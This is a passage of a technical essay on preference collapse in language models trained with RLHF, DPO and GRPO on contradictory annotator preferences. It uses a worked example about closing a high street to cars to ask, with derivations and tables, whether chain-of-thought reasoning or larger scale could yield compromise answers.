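# Can Reasoning or Greater Scale Prevent Preference Collapse in Language Models Trained on Contradictory Preferences?

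## Preference training and the possible results of disagreement

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust it, during post-training, so that it answers questions usefully. Much of post-training uses human judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. When people disagree, the trained model may show preference collapse, which means it gives the majority's answer far more often than the majority's share of the people would suggest, and in the extreme case always. It is not yet known whether a model that reasons in writing before it answers, or a much larger model, would instead find an answer that reconciles the two camps.

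### How a model learns from comparisons

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. SFT minimizes the loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model π gives to the sample answer y after the prompt x. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a model without SFT may follow a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a model with SFT answers that the capital is Paris.

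Comparisons need other machinery, because a choice between two answers does not reveal how good either one is. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a number, its reward r, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards correspond to an even split among annotators. A reward gap of about 0.41 corresponds to a 60/40 split, and a gap of about 2.2 to a 90/10 split. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to assign rewards that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no annotator has seen.

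In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers. The objective also contains a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the model as SFT left it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

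The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the reference model's, and the KL weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may settle on a single high-reward answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when λ is small, even a slight difference in reward can shift a great deal of probability.

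Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. They showed that, at the optimum, an answer's reward equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that involves only the language model:

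$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the answer the annotator preferred and y_l is the one the annotator rejected. Training on each comparison raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l. On a contested prompt, the next annotator may prefer the other answer, and training on that choice shifts the relative probability in the opposite direction.

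Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of an older method with lower memory use. The model writes a group of G answers to one prompt, and each answer receives an "advantage", its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

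If two answers out of eight earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, the two get an advantage of about 1.7 and become more likely, while the six get about −0.6 and become less likely. Training cannot directly reinforce an answer that the model never writes, including a compromise. GRPO can include the same KL penalty as RLHF, as in the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

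The rewards in GRPO can come from a reward model or from a mechanical check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a check that gives 1 if the final answer matches a known correct one and 0 if it does not. The model usually works through the problem in writing first, in a chain of thought. Since only the final answer earns reward, training favours whatever working leads to correct answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 come from this process. According to Lambert, R1's developers first trained it on over 100,000 reasoning samples, then ran large-scale RLVR, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 filtered samples, and finished with reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. A reasoning model trained this way has therefore also gone through preference training, so the problem of divided annotators applies to it too.

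### Disagreement and error

Preferences are contradictory when, for the same prompt, some people prefer answer A to answer B and others prefer B to A for lasting reasons. An annotator who misread an answer, or overlooked a false statement in it, has instead made a labelling error and would presumably correct the choice once someone pointed this out. Averaging over many annotators corrects such errors well, but it also removes the minority's view when preferences are contradictory.

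According to Halpern and colleagues, standard practice treats conflicting labels as noisy observations of one common truth. Many developers replace the individual votes with the majority's choice before training, so a 60/40 split enters the data as 100/0.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the disagreement is error, using the individual votes in two datasets: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs of answers and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. The researchers set aside pairs on which all annotators saw a tie or had only a slight preference, but annotators still chose opposite answers on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. After reading samples by hand, the researchers identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes.

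| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows two readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
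| Errors | False or broken answers | 14% | 24% |

A single disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Sorting the disagreements also took judgement. When three of the researchers labelled the same new examples, their agreement (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect) was just under 0.6. Even if we allow generously for this inconsistency, errors account for a minor part of the disagreements.

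The 39% and the 24% are not, however, rates of conflict over values. Preferences for short and long answers do contradict each other, but a user can resolve the conflict by asking for a short answer, and can resolve an ambiguous prompt by explaining it. Disagreements that are harder to resolve occur mainly among the refusals. One MultiPref prompt was a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; one answer rejected the practice and the other began to list methods. Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models, even when trained on every individual vote, scored the two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

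### Six answers to one divided prompt

The prompt "Should the city close its high street to cars?" is adapted from an example about car-free streets in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026). Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer answer A, which recommends closing the street for clean air and safe walking. The other 40% prefer answer B, which recommends keeping it open because shopkeepers and people with limited mobility depend on access. Both groups have read the prompt and the answers correctly. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the results of training show up over many runs of the same prompt.

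After collapse, the model recommends closure in all of 100 runs, or nearly all.

With mixing, the model recommends closing the street in some runs and keeping it open in the others, perhaps in a ratio of 60 to 40. Both camps are represented across the population, but each user sees only one side's answer, chosen by chance. This would be plainly wrong on factual matters. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should know about a misconception held by half of all people, but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject. The case against mixing is weaker for the high street, since neither camp is mistaken.

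Preference training can favour vague averages of conflicting views, which offend nobody but make no recommendation, such as "The city should take a balanced approach that considers the needs of everyone who uses the street." Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of reward for each answer, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random rival. The Borda score favours wide acceptability over strong support, and its critics have long complained that this helps bland candidates.

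Averaging two preferences is easy to confuse with keeping a mixture of both. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small early language model, under two preferences for different text lengths. It reports that, with balanced selection, the model kept a broad spread of lengths instead of settling on one compromise length, and that the spread was broader when the two targets were further apart. The paper measured this spread with entropy, which cannot distinguish two clusters around the targets from an even spread between them. Word counts also have an obvious midpoint, unlike policies for a high street.

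In steerable answering, the model's answer depends on the perspective the user states. For example, the answer favors B if the user tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, and A if the user puts air quality first. A user who states no perspective still gets a default answer, which may be the collapsed one.

Listing means giving the opposing views in one answer. The model might say that supporters of closure point to air quality and safety, while opponents point to access and trade. The reader learns what the dispute is about but has to resolve it alone.

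A synthesis might be "Close the street to through traffic from ten to six, admit deliveries before ten and disabled permit holders at any hour, and review shop takings after a year." To count as a synthesis, an answer must meet the main concerns of both camps, and each camp must prefer it to the other camp's answer, though neither has to like it best. That preference alone is too weak a test, because both camps might also prefer an empty answer to the opposing one. This dispute leaves room for trade-offs over hours and permits, but a question of principle, such as whether hitting a pet is ever acceptable, may not.

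### Where synthesis stands among the kinds of pluralism

Most research on training models for people who disagree uses the classification that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) give in *Position*. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Reasonable answers include those supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence and those that a significant part of the population would accept. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a stated perspective in its answers. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

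On the high street prompt, listing is a form of Overton pluralism, and steerable answering is a form of steerable pluralism. Mixing is distributional pluralism if its proportions are 60 to 40, whereas mixing at 80 to 20 would underrepresent the minority. Collapse and the vague average meet none of the definitions.

Synthesis meets none of them either. A reader who sees only the timed closure does not learn that most annotators wanted the street closed outright, so the answer fails to cover the reasonable views. It also follows no perspective that a user has stated. A model that offered it every time would be far out of line with the population, in which perhaps nobody had thought of it. Sorensen and colleagues do allow a single response to be Overton-pluralistic if it "synthesizes" the whole set of reasonable answers, but they mean that the response covers the set, as a good list does. It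 does not have to reconcile the answers.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) identifies aggregation as the common feature of the three kinds, since each concerns whether a model's outputs, taken together, reflect the diversity of views. Whether a model has produced a synthesis, by contrast, depends on a single answer and how two camps receive it. Wu and Bodhwani organise their survey of 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring areas by the same three aims, and warn that optimising for one broadly acceptable response differs from representing the range of preferences among the people a model serves. This is a fair objection to treating synthesis as the goal everywhere, since a compromise can hide how deep a disagreement goes, but it does not bear on whether reasoning or scale would produce a synthesis.

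### Ability, training and the two hopes

That narrower question has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is whether a model can compose a synthesis at all, for instance when a user explicitly asks for one. The second is whether training on contradictory preferences leads it to give one without being asked, which it might not do even if it can write one on request.

The Borda score shows how this might happen. Suppose the timed closure is compared with A, the majority's answer, and B, the minority's, and everyone ranks their own camp's answer first and the timed closure second. A wins 60% of comparisons against either rival and scores 0.6. The timed closure wins 40% against A and 60% against B, so it scores 0.5, and B scores 0.4. The timed closure would come first only if more than a sixth of the majority camp preferred it to A, assuming the minority camp still put B first.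 So training may continue to favour A even when the model is able to write the compromise and annotators rank it second.

The strongest case for reasoning is that it lets a model work through the disagreement before it answers. A model that answers at once must choose between closing the street and keeping it open within a few words, so its learned bias decides which. With a chain of thought, it can first write down what each camp wants, identify that the opponents care more about access than about traffic itself, draft a proposal, check it against both sets of complaints and revise it. This resembles searching for an answer that meets several constraints, which chains of thought have helped models do in mathematics and programming.

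Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, come close to this view. They used RLVR to train two small models to answer from a given perspective, and concluded that it encourages a model to consider several viewpoints in its chain of thought. They read 20 chains of thought from which a second model had failed to infer the final answer, and all 20 contained phrases like "on the other hand". But this sample included only unclear cases, and training gave a reward of 1 to the answer that matched the stated value or the named group's most common choice. The models considered several viewpoints in these cases but were trained to end with one side's answer. This shows success at steerability but doesn't test whether the models can synthesize the viewpoints.

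Two further findings make the hope more plausible. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on opposing answers from demographic groups and found that reasoning reduced amplification, the gap between a model's lean towards a group and that group's share of the training data. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), chain-of-thought reasoning reduced the rate at which models went along with an incorrect majority in the prompt from 13.3% to 6.7%. However, reasoning could expose that majority's mistake, whereas the 60% who want the street closed have not made one.

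Greater scale might help because a larger model can represent more minority views and the reasons for them, and may contain more information about the permits, time limits and exemptions used in practical compromises. On this view, a smaller model gives the majority's answer because it can represent little else. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) comes closest to supporting this. It compares two models from Google's Gemma family on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whose lives to save, and reports that alignment succeeded with the newer 31-billion-parameter model but not with the earlier, smaller one. The paper links this result to prior findings that preference alignment improves with model size.

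The comparison changes the model's generation along with its size, so it cannot isolate the effect of scale. Closer agreement with human preferences also does not show that a model has reconciled them. In the same paper, about 59% of the human comparisons fit an ethic that protects the vulnerable, while 26% fit one that favours people of high status over children and pregnant women. A model could move closer to the aggregate of those judgements by following the 59% more reliably.

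## What the mathematics of the training objective implies

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which shows what would happen to a 60/40 split among annotators if training worked perfectly. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Consider the following distribution, in which the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

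$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Solving this for the reward gives the relation behind DPO, r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z. If we put that in place of r(y), the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. At the optimum, each answer has its original probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/λ) and then rescaled. When we compare two answers, Z cancels:

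$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\lambda}$$

### The 60/40 prompt at the optimum

On the high street prompt, the 60/40 split gives a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41, so the last factor in the formula is 1.5 to the power 1/λ. The table shows how often the trained model would recommend closing the street.

| Reference model's share for A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
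|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |

Only the cell with λ = 1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often reproduces the annotators' split. If the reference model already gives A 90% of the time, no value of λ brings that share below 90%, because the reward can only add to A's lead. The majority's answer can also end up less common, as the bottom row shows. If the reference model rarely recommends closure (A), the trained model still rarely does so at λ = 1, and A overtakes B only when λ falls below about 0.18.

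These figures depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. They also assume the reward model has learned the gap of 0.41 correctly, which is optimistic given what Zhang and colleagues found about disputed pairs. If the reward model instead favors A by the reward gap that corresponds to a 90/10 split, the trained model recommends closure 90% of the time, even when the reference model is split 50/50 and λ = 1.

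The formula also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training reaches the optimum. Real runs stop earlier, which usually leaves the model closer to its starting point. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, so it overfits more easily. The table therefore describes where training is heading and doesn't predict where a particular model will end up.

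### Two accounts of collapse

The term "preference collapse" comes from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer, that answer has a slightly higher reward, and a model trained without a penalty maximizes its average reward by giving that answer every time. Some penalty is therefore necessary, but they argue that the usual one, the KL divergence, introduces its own bias because it pulls the model towards a reference model not yet trained on preferences. In the extreme case, where the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, even a perfectly accurate reward model can't restore that answer. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family (f-divergences) does not remove the bias.

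Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by sampling two answers per prompt from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and computing one answer's share of the pair's combined probability. These shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' preferences on the same pairs were much more spread out.

This evidence is weaker than it looks for disputes like the one over the high street. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, and the researchers suspect that length explains the pattern. Two texts that both recommend closure could differ in probability by a factor of a billion. Only the total probability of all texts that recommend keeping the street open matters for the minority. If every wording of a recommendation earns the same reward, the formula applies unchanged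 to these totals. A reference model can give two texts extremely different probabilities while giving the two recommendations fairly similar total probabilities.

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a term that favours spread-out answers:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\big]$$

The solution is π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), which does not depend on the reference model. In the high street example, it gives 60/40. When applied directly to language, though, the method produced poor text, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the new term spreads probability over them too. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is, where lower is usually better) reached about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably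 high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

They then measured the divergence between each trained model's preferences and its reward model's, where zero would be a perfect match. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's answers also became more than twice as long on average. Both models improved but were still some way from matching their reward models, which may not accurately reflect the annotators' preferences. Even a perfect match would produce mixing, in which no user gets a compromise.

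*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) starts from the same formula but attributes more of the collapse to common training settings. At λ = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. In the high-street example, the odds in favour of A would be a 177-digit number.

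When two answers earn exactly the same reward, as two correct answers do in RLVR, the exponential factor is 1, so the answers keep the odds they had in the reference model, whatever λ is. If a developer decided that A and B were equally good and rewarded them equally, a model that started at 90/10 would still have its optimum at 90/10.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to print either 1 or 2. The reward was 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across several values of λ, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model printing only one of the two numbers. In most of them it was 1, which had been the more likely output from the start.

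The formula only partly explains this, because it predicts that the two numbers keep their original odds, however uneven, and does not explain why the less likely one would take over in any run. Drift probably explains the rest. Training reinforces whichever rewarded answers the model happens to sample, so it samples them more often afterwards. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that under GRPO without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, this process ends in a single answer with probability 1, even when several answers are equally correct. Real training can therefore collapse further than the optimum of its objective.

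GX-Chen and colleagues propose fixing this by raising the reward for good answers that the reference model seldom gives, by exactly enough to make every answer above a quality threshold equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on open-ended chat, their method produced more distinct kinds of answer per prompt than GRPO did (4.6 against 4.0 in the better of its two versions) and also scored higher with a separate reward model.

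In the high street example, this fix would give A and B half the answers each if both passed the threshold. It would do the same if the annotators had split 90/10, so it protects a minority view but doesn't reflect how many annotators hold it. A compromise would also get an equal share if it passed the threshold and the model wrote it during training.

Other papers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse or causes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. This conclusion holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, because the proof allows an answer's probability to fall as low as one in 10⁴³. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to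 the reward term and argues that the penalty counteracts it but that developers must tune it carefully. Raheja and Pochhi attribute collapse to penalties that are too strong.

A large λ, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, preserves whatever imbalance that model has, while a small λ magnifies the imbalance among annotators. This fits the finding in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) that the penalty preserves diversity when the base model is already capable, but somewhat reduces training accuracy. Staying close to the reference model helps if that model is diverse, but if it already leans 90% towards the majority, tuning the penalty can't bring back the missing minority answers.

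### Where a chain of thought enters the formula

Let c be a reasoning model's chain of thought and y its answer. The following derivation is original and not a published result, although it only applies the standard formula to the pair (c, y). It assumes that the reward depends on the answer alone and that the KL penalty covers every token of both the chain and the answer. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(c, y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c, y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

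Since the exponential factor does not involve c, we can sum over all chains and leave it outside the sum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_c \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c, y)\right] e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the reference model gives answer y after its usual reasoning, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. So reasoning affects the optimum only by changing how likely each answer is before preference training begins.

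Dividing the first equation by the second gives π\*(c|y) = π_ref(c|y). Among the chains that end in A, the optimal policy keeps each kind in the same proportion as the reference model. Preference training makes chains that end in A more frequent, but it does not make their deliberation any fairer to the other camp.

How much reasoning changes the high street result depends heavily on λ. Suppose the reference model recommends closure 90% of the time when it answers at once and 50% of the time when it reasons first. At λ = 1, reasoning would reduce the final share of answers recommending closure from 93% to 60%, which matches the annotators. At λ = 0.1, it would reduce that share only from 99.8% to 98%. To end at 60% with λ = 0.1, the reference model would have to recommend closure only about 2.5% of the time after reasoning.

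The effect of reasoning depends on what the penalty covers. If it covers the answer but not the chain, the model can change its reasoning without being penalized. Its best strategy is then to write whatever chain makes the reference model most likely to give the top-scoring answer. If some chain makes the reference model almost always recommend closure, A's share approaches 100% even with λ = 1 and an even split at the start. In this setup, reasoning would make collapse worse.

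The result could reverse if the reward also depends on the chain. A reward model that reads the reasoning might give higher rewards to chains that take both camps seriously, and some of those chains may lead to different answers. A reward model that reasons before scoring could also assign different rewards to A and B. Neither case contradicts the derivation, because both change the reward r.

The derivation also takes the reference model as given, but training for reasoning can change it. If preference training follows RLVR, as it did for DeepSeek R1, and uses the resulting reasoning model as its reference, π_ref already includes any change RLVR made to the relative probabilities of A and B. We can't determine the direction of that change from the mathematics.

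Model size affects the same terms in the formula. A larger language model may have a different π_ref, and a larger reward model may assign different rewards, but neither changes the exponential factor that turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability.

### When a synthesis wins

Reasoning could make a bigger difference if it led the model to an answer other than A or B, such as the timed closure, S. But if everyone ranks their own camp's answer first and S second, and always chooses accordingly, S loses to A by 40% to 60%, as in the earlier Borda example. A then has the highest reward, so at the optimum S is less likely relative to A than it was in the reference model. A developer could avoid this by changing the objective to reward agreement between the camps directly.

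People are usually less consistent than this when two options are almost equally good. Suppose each person's utility is 1 for their own side's answer, −1 for the other side's and 0.8 for S, and that each person chooses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for their own utilities. A member of the majority then picks S over A with probability σ(0.8 − 1), which is 45%. A member of the minority does so with probability σ(0.8 + 1), which is 86%. Overall,

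$$0.6 \times 0.450 + 0.4 \times 0.858 = 0.613$$

so S beats A by about 61% to 39%. It beats B by about 69% to 31%. S would still break even with A if its utility to both camps were only about 0.23.

S wins because the majority loses little by accepting it, while the minority gains a lot. These differences in strength of preference affect the vote totals only when choices are noisy. Multiplying all the utilities by a factor k makes people's choices more consistent, and S stops winning when k reaches about 8. At that point, only a sixth of the majority's choices still go to S.

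It's not obvious where annotators on contested questions fall on this scale. Someone who cares about clean air might be nearly indifferent between a full closure and a timed one, but someone who sees it as a matter of principle would not be.

The next table combines the votes with the optimum formula. The calculation assumes that annotators compare all three pairs equally often, that the reward model fits Bradley-Terry rewards to the results, and that the reference model's answers other than S are split evenly between A and B. The fitted reward of S is 0.48 higher than A's when choices are noisy and 0.27 lower when they are consistent.

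| Annotators' choices | S in the reference model | S after training, λ = 1 | S after training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy: S beats A, 61 to 39 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 19% |
| | 10% | 17% | 96% |
| Consistent: S loses to A, 40 to 60 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| | 10% | 10% | 1.4% |

If annotators favour S, reasoning can help a great deal. Suppose that a model writes S once in a thousand runs when it answers at once, and once in ten when it reasons first. At λ = 0.1, this difference raises S's share of the answers after training from 19% to 96%. The small λ that would otherwise eliminate the minority's answer now favours the compromise. But if annotators slightly favour A, training removes almost all of the gain from reasoning.

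The consistent votes also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds of A over S and of S over B must add up to the log-odds of A over B. Here all three are 0.41, so the first two add up to twice the third. The fitted rewards are therefore a compromise and predict none of the three results exactly. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a measure of this mismatch that is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry model fits, and notes that even preferences with a consistent ordering can fail to fit one. In the noisy example the mismatch is small, about 0.05.

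All of these calculations give S a reward, which it may not have in practice. If annotators compare only A with B, the DPO loss contains no term for S. The probability of S can still change, because every answer depends on the same model parameters, but no vote determines whether it goes up or down. In RLHF, the reward model gives S a score based on what it learned from other comparisons. It may have learned that people like practical compromises, or merely that they like answers that recommend closure, and votes on A and B can't determine which.

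The model must also write S during reinforcement learning. With groups of eight answers, as in the earlier GRPO example, a model that writes S once in a thousand answers will produce it in fewer than 1% of groups, while one that writes it once in ten will produce it in 57%. Reasoning can therefore also help by making the model more likely to write the compromise during training.

Even when S is among the candidates, the choice of pairs can decide whether it wins. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. Its optimum has the same form as before, with an answer's average win rate in place of its reward:

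$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}\Big)$$

Here P_ij is the share of people who prefer answer i to answer j, and μ_j is how often answer j appears in the comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling answers guarantees that an answer will rank first whenever it beats every other answer. But for any given prompt that has such an answer, some way of sampling ranks it first.

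Suppose that S is a compromise between answers A and B, and that 55% of people rank the three from best to worst as A, S, B, 35% as B, S, A, and 10% as S, B, A. A beats S by 55% to 45%, but S beats B in 65% of comparisons, while A beats B in only 55%. If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability, IPO makes S more likely than A when B accounts for more than a third of the sampled answers, and less likely when B accounts for less.

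Developers often collect comparisons between answers the current model has written. A model that already favours A seldom writes B, so few comparisons can show S's advantage. Chen and colleagues also find that, for many preference patterns, sampling the popular answers more often widens their lead, and that repeated rounds can end in collapse.

### What the votes leave out

Some difficulties come from the votes themselves, so a larger model trained on the same votes has them too. For example, votes do not record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average utility of an answer across a varied population. The paper credits this result to earlier work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing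 from the data, such as whether an annotator uses a wheelchair.

Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 0.41 units of utility. With Bradley-Terry noise, 60% of the votes go to A. Now suppose 65% of people prefer A by 2.5 units and the other 35% prefer B by 10. A still gets 60% of the votes. On average, A is better for the first population, but B is better for the second by almost 2 units. The votes are identical, so no method that uses only these votes can distinguish the two populations.

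Standard training recovers the Borda ranking rather than the ranking by average utility, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that DPO does too. This can lead to a worse result for the high street. People in the consistent example may have the same relative utilities as those in the noisy one, in which case training still puts A first even though its average utility is only 0.2 and S's is 0.8.

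The case for larger models has some force here because the impossibility result assumes that comparisons are the only source of information. A language model is also trained on many texts about why people need access to shops, and a larger one may be better at inferring that their objection is the stronger one. However, the standard objective does not reward the model for inferring this correctly. The model can use what it learned from those texts to write S, but the reward for S is still fitted to the votes.

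Votes on pairs of answers also don't reveal which preference groups exist. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that a finite number of binary comparisons per person cannot identify the underlying preferences, even with infinitely many people. Rankings of three or more answers can, even if they are incomplete.

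This bears directly on whether training can recognise a synthesis. In the consistent example, A beats S, S beats B and A beats B, each by 60% to 40%, and everyone ranks S second. Now take a different population and divide it equally among five rankings:

- A, S, B
- A, B, S
- S, A, B
- S, B, A
- B, A, S

Every pair again splits 60/40 in the same direction, but in this population 40% of people rank S first and another 40% rank it last. S is the favourite of a third faction here, whereas in the other population it is a compromise that everyone can accept. If each person judges only one pair, the two populations produce exactly the same data.

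A developer could gather more information than this by recording who cast each vote, asking the same person about several pairs, or collecting full rankings. Chidambaram and colleagues propose a version of DPO that infers types of annotator and trains a separate model for each. They then propose combining these into a single model by minimizing the largest regret, the amount by which a group falls short of its best result. With the utilities above, a rule of this kind would choose S if it were available, because S leaves each camp only 0.2 units short of its favourite answer, while A leaves the minority 2 units short.

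Developers lose further information when they force annotators to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how much of the disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences and how much comes from people who had no clear preference but had to pick an answer. A 60/40 split could come from two committed camps, or from 20% who want the street closed and 80% who don't mind and choose at random. The second population has little need for a synthesis, but its votes look the same as the first's.

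In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how much such gaps in the data can reduce average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility. They assume that each person chooses according to an individual Bradley-Terry model, as in the noisy example, and their results depend on k, the factor used above to measure how sharply people choose. For large k, the best distortion any method can guarantee is about k/2, so some loss is unavoidable whatever the size of the model. RLHF and DPO do worse, with a distortion of at least about k even without a KL constraint. With the constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially in k or be unbounded, depending on which pairs the annotators compare.

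These are worst cases, and ordinary prompts may be far milder. In the consistent high street example, if people value the other side's answer at 0 and their own side's at 2, A has an average utility of 1.2 and S has 1.8, a ratio of 1.5. The individual Bradley-Terry model is also a simplification, since people may choose carefully on one prompt and carelessly on the next.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the k/2 guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture. But its better guarantee on average utility does not protect a minority on a particular prompt. When 60% of people consistently prefer A to both B and S, the only mixture that meets the Nash condition gives answer A every time.

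## Training experiments on opposing preferences without reasoning

Opposing choices on the same prompt partly cancel in the DPO loss. Let m be the margin by which the model's implicit reward for A exceeds its reward for B. For the 60/40 split over the high street, the average loss is

$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(m) - 0.4\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

and its slope is σ(m) − 0.6. At the start of training, m is zero and the slope is −0.1, compared with −0.5 if all annotators had chosen A. Four-fifths of the push therefore cancels out, and the rest favours the majority. The two camps balance when m reaches 0.41, and for the minority's choice the same margin is −0.41.

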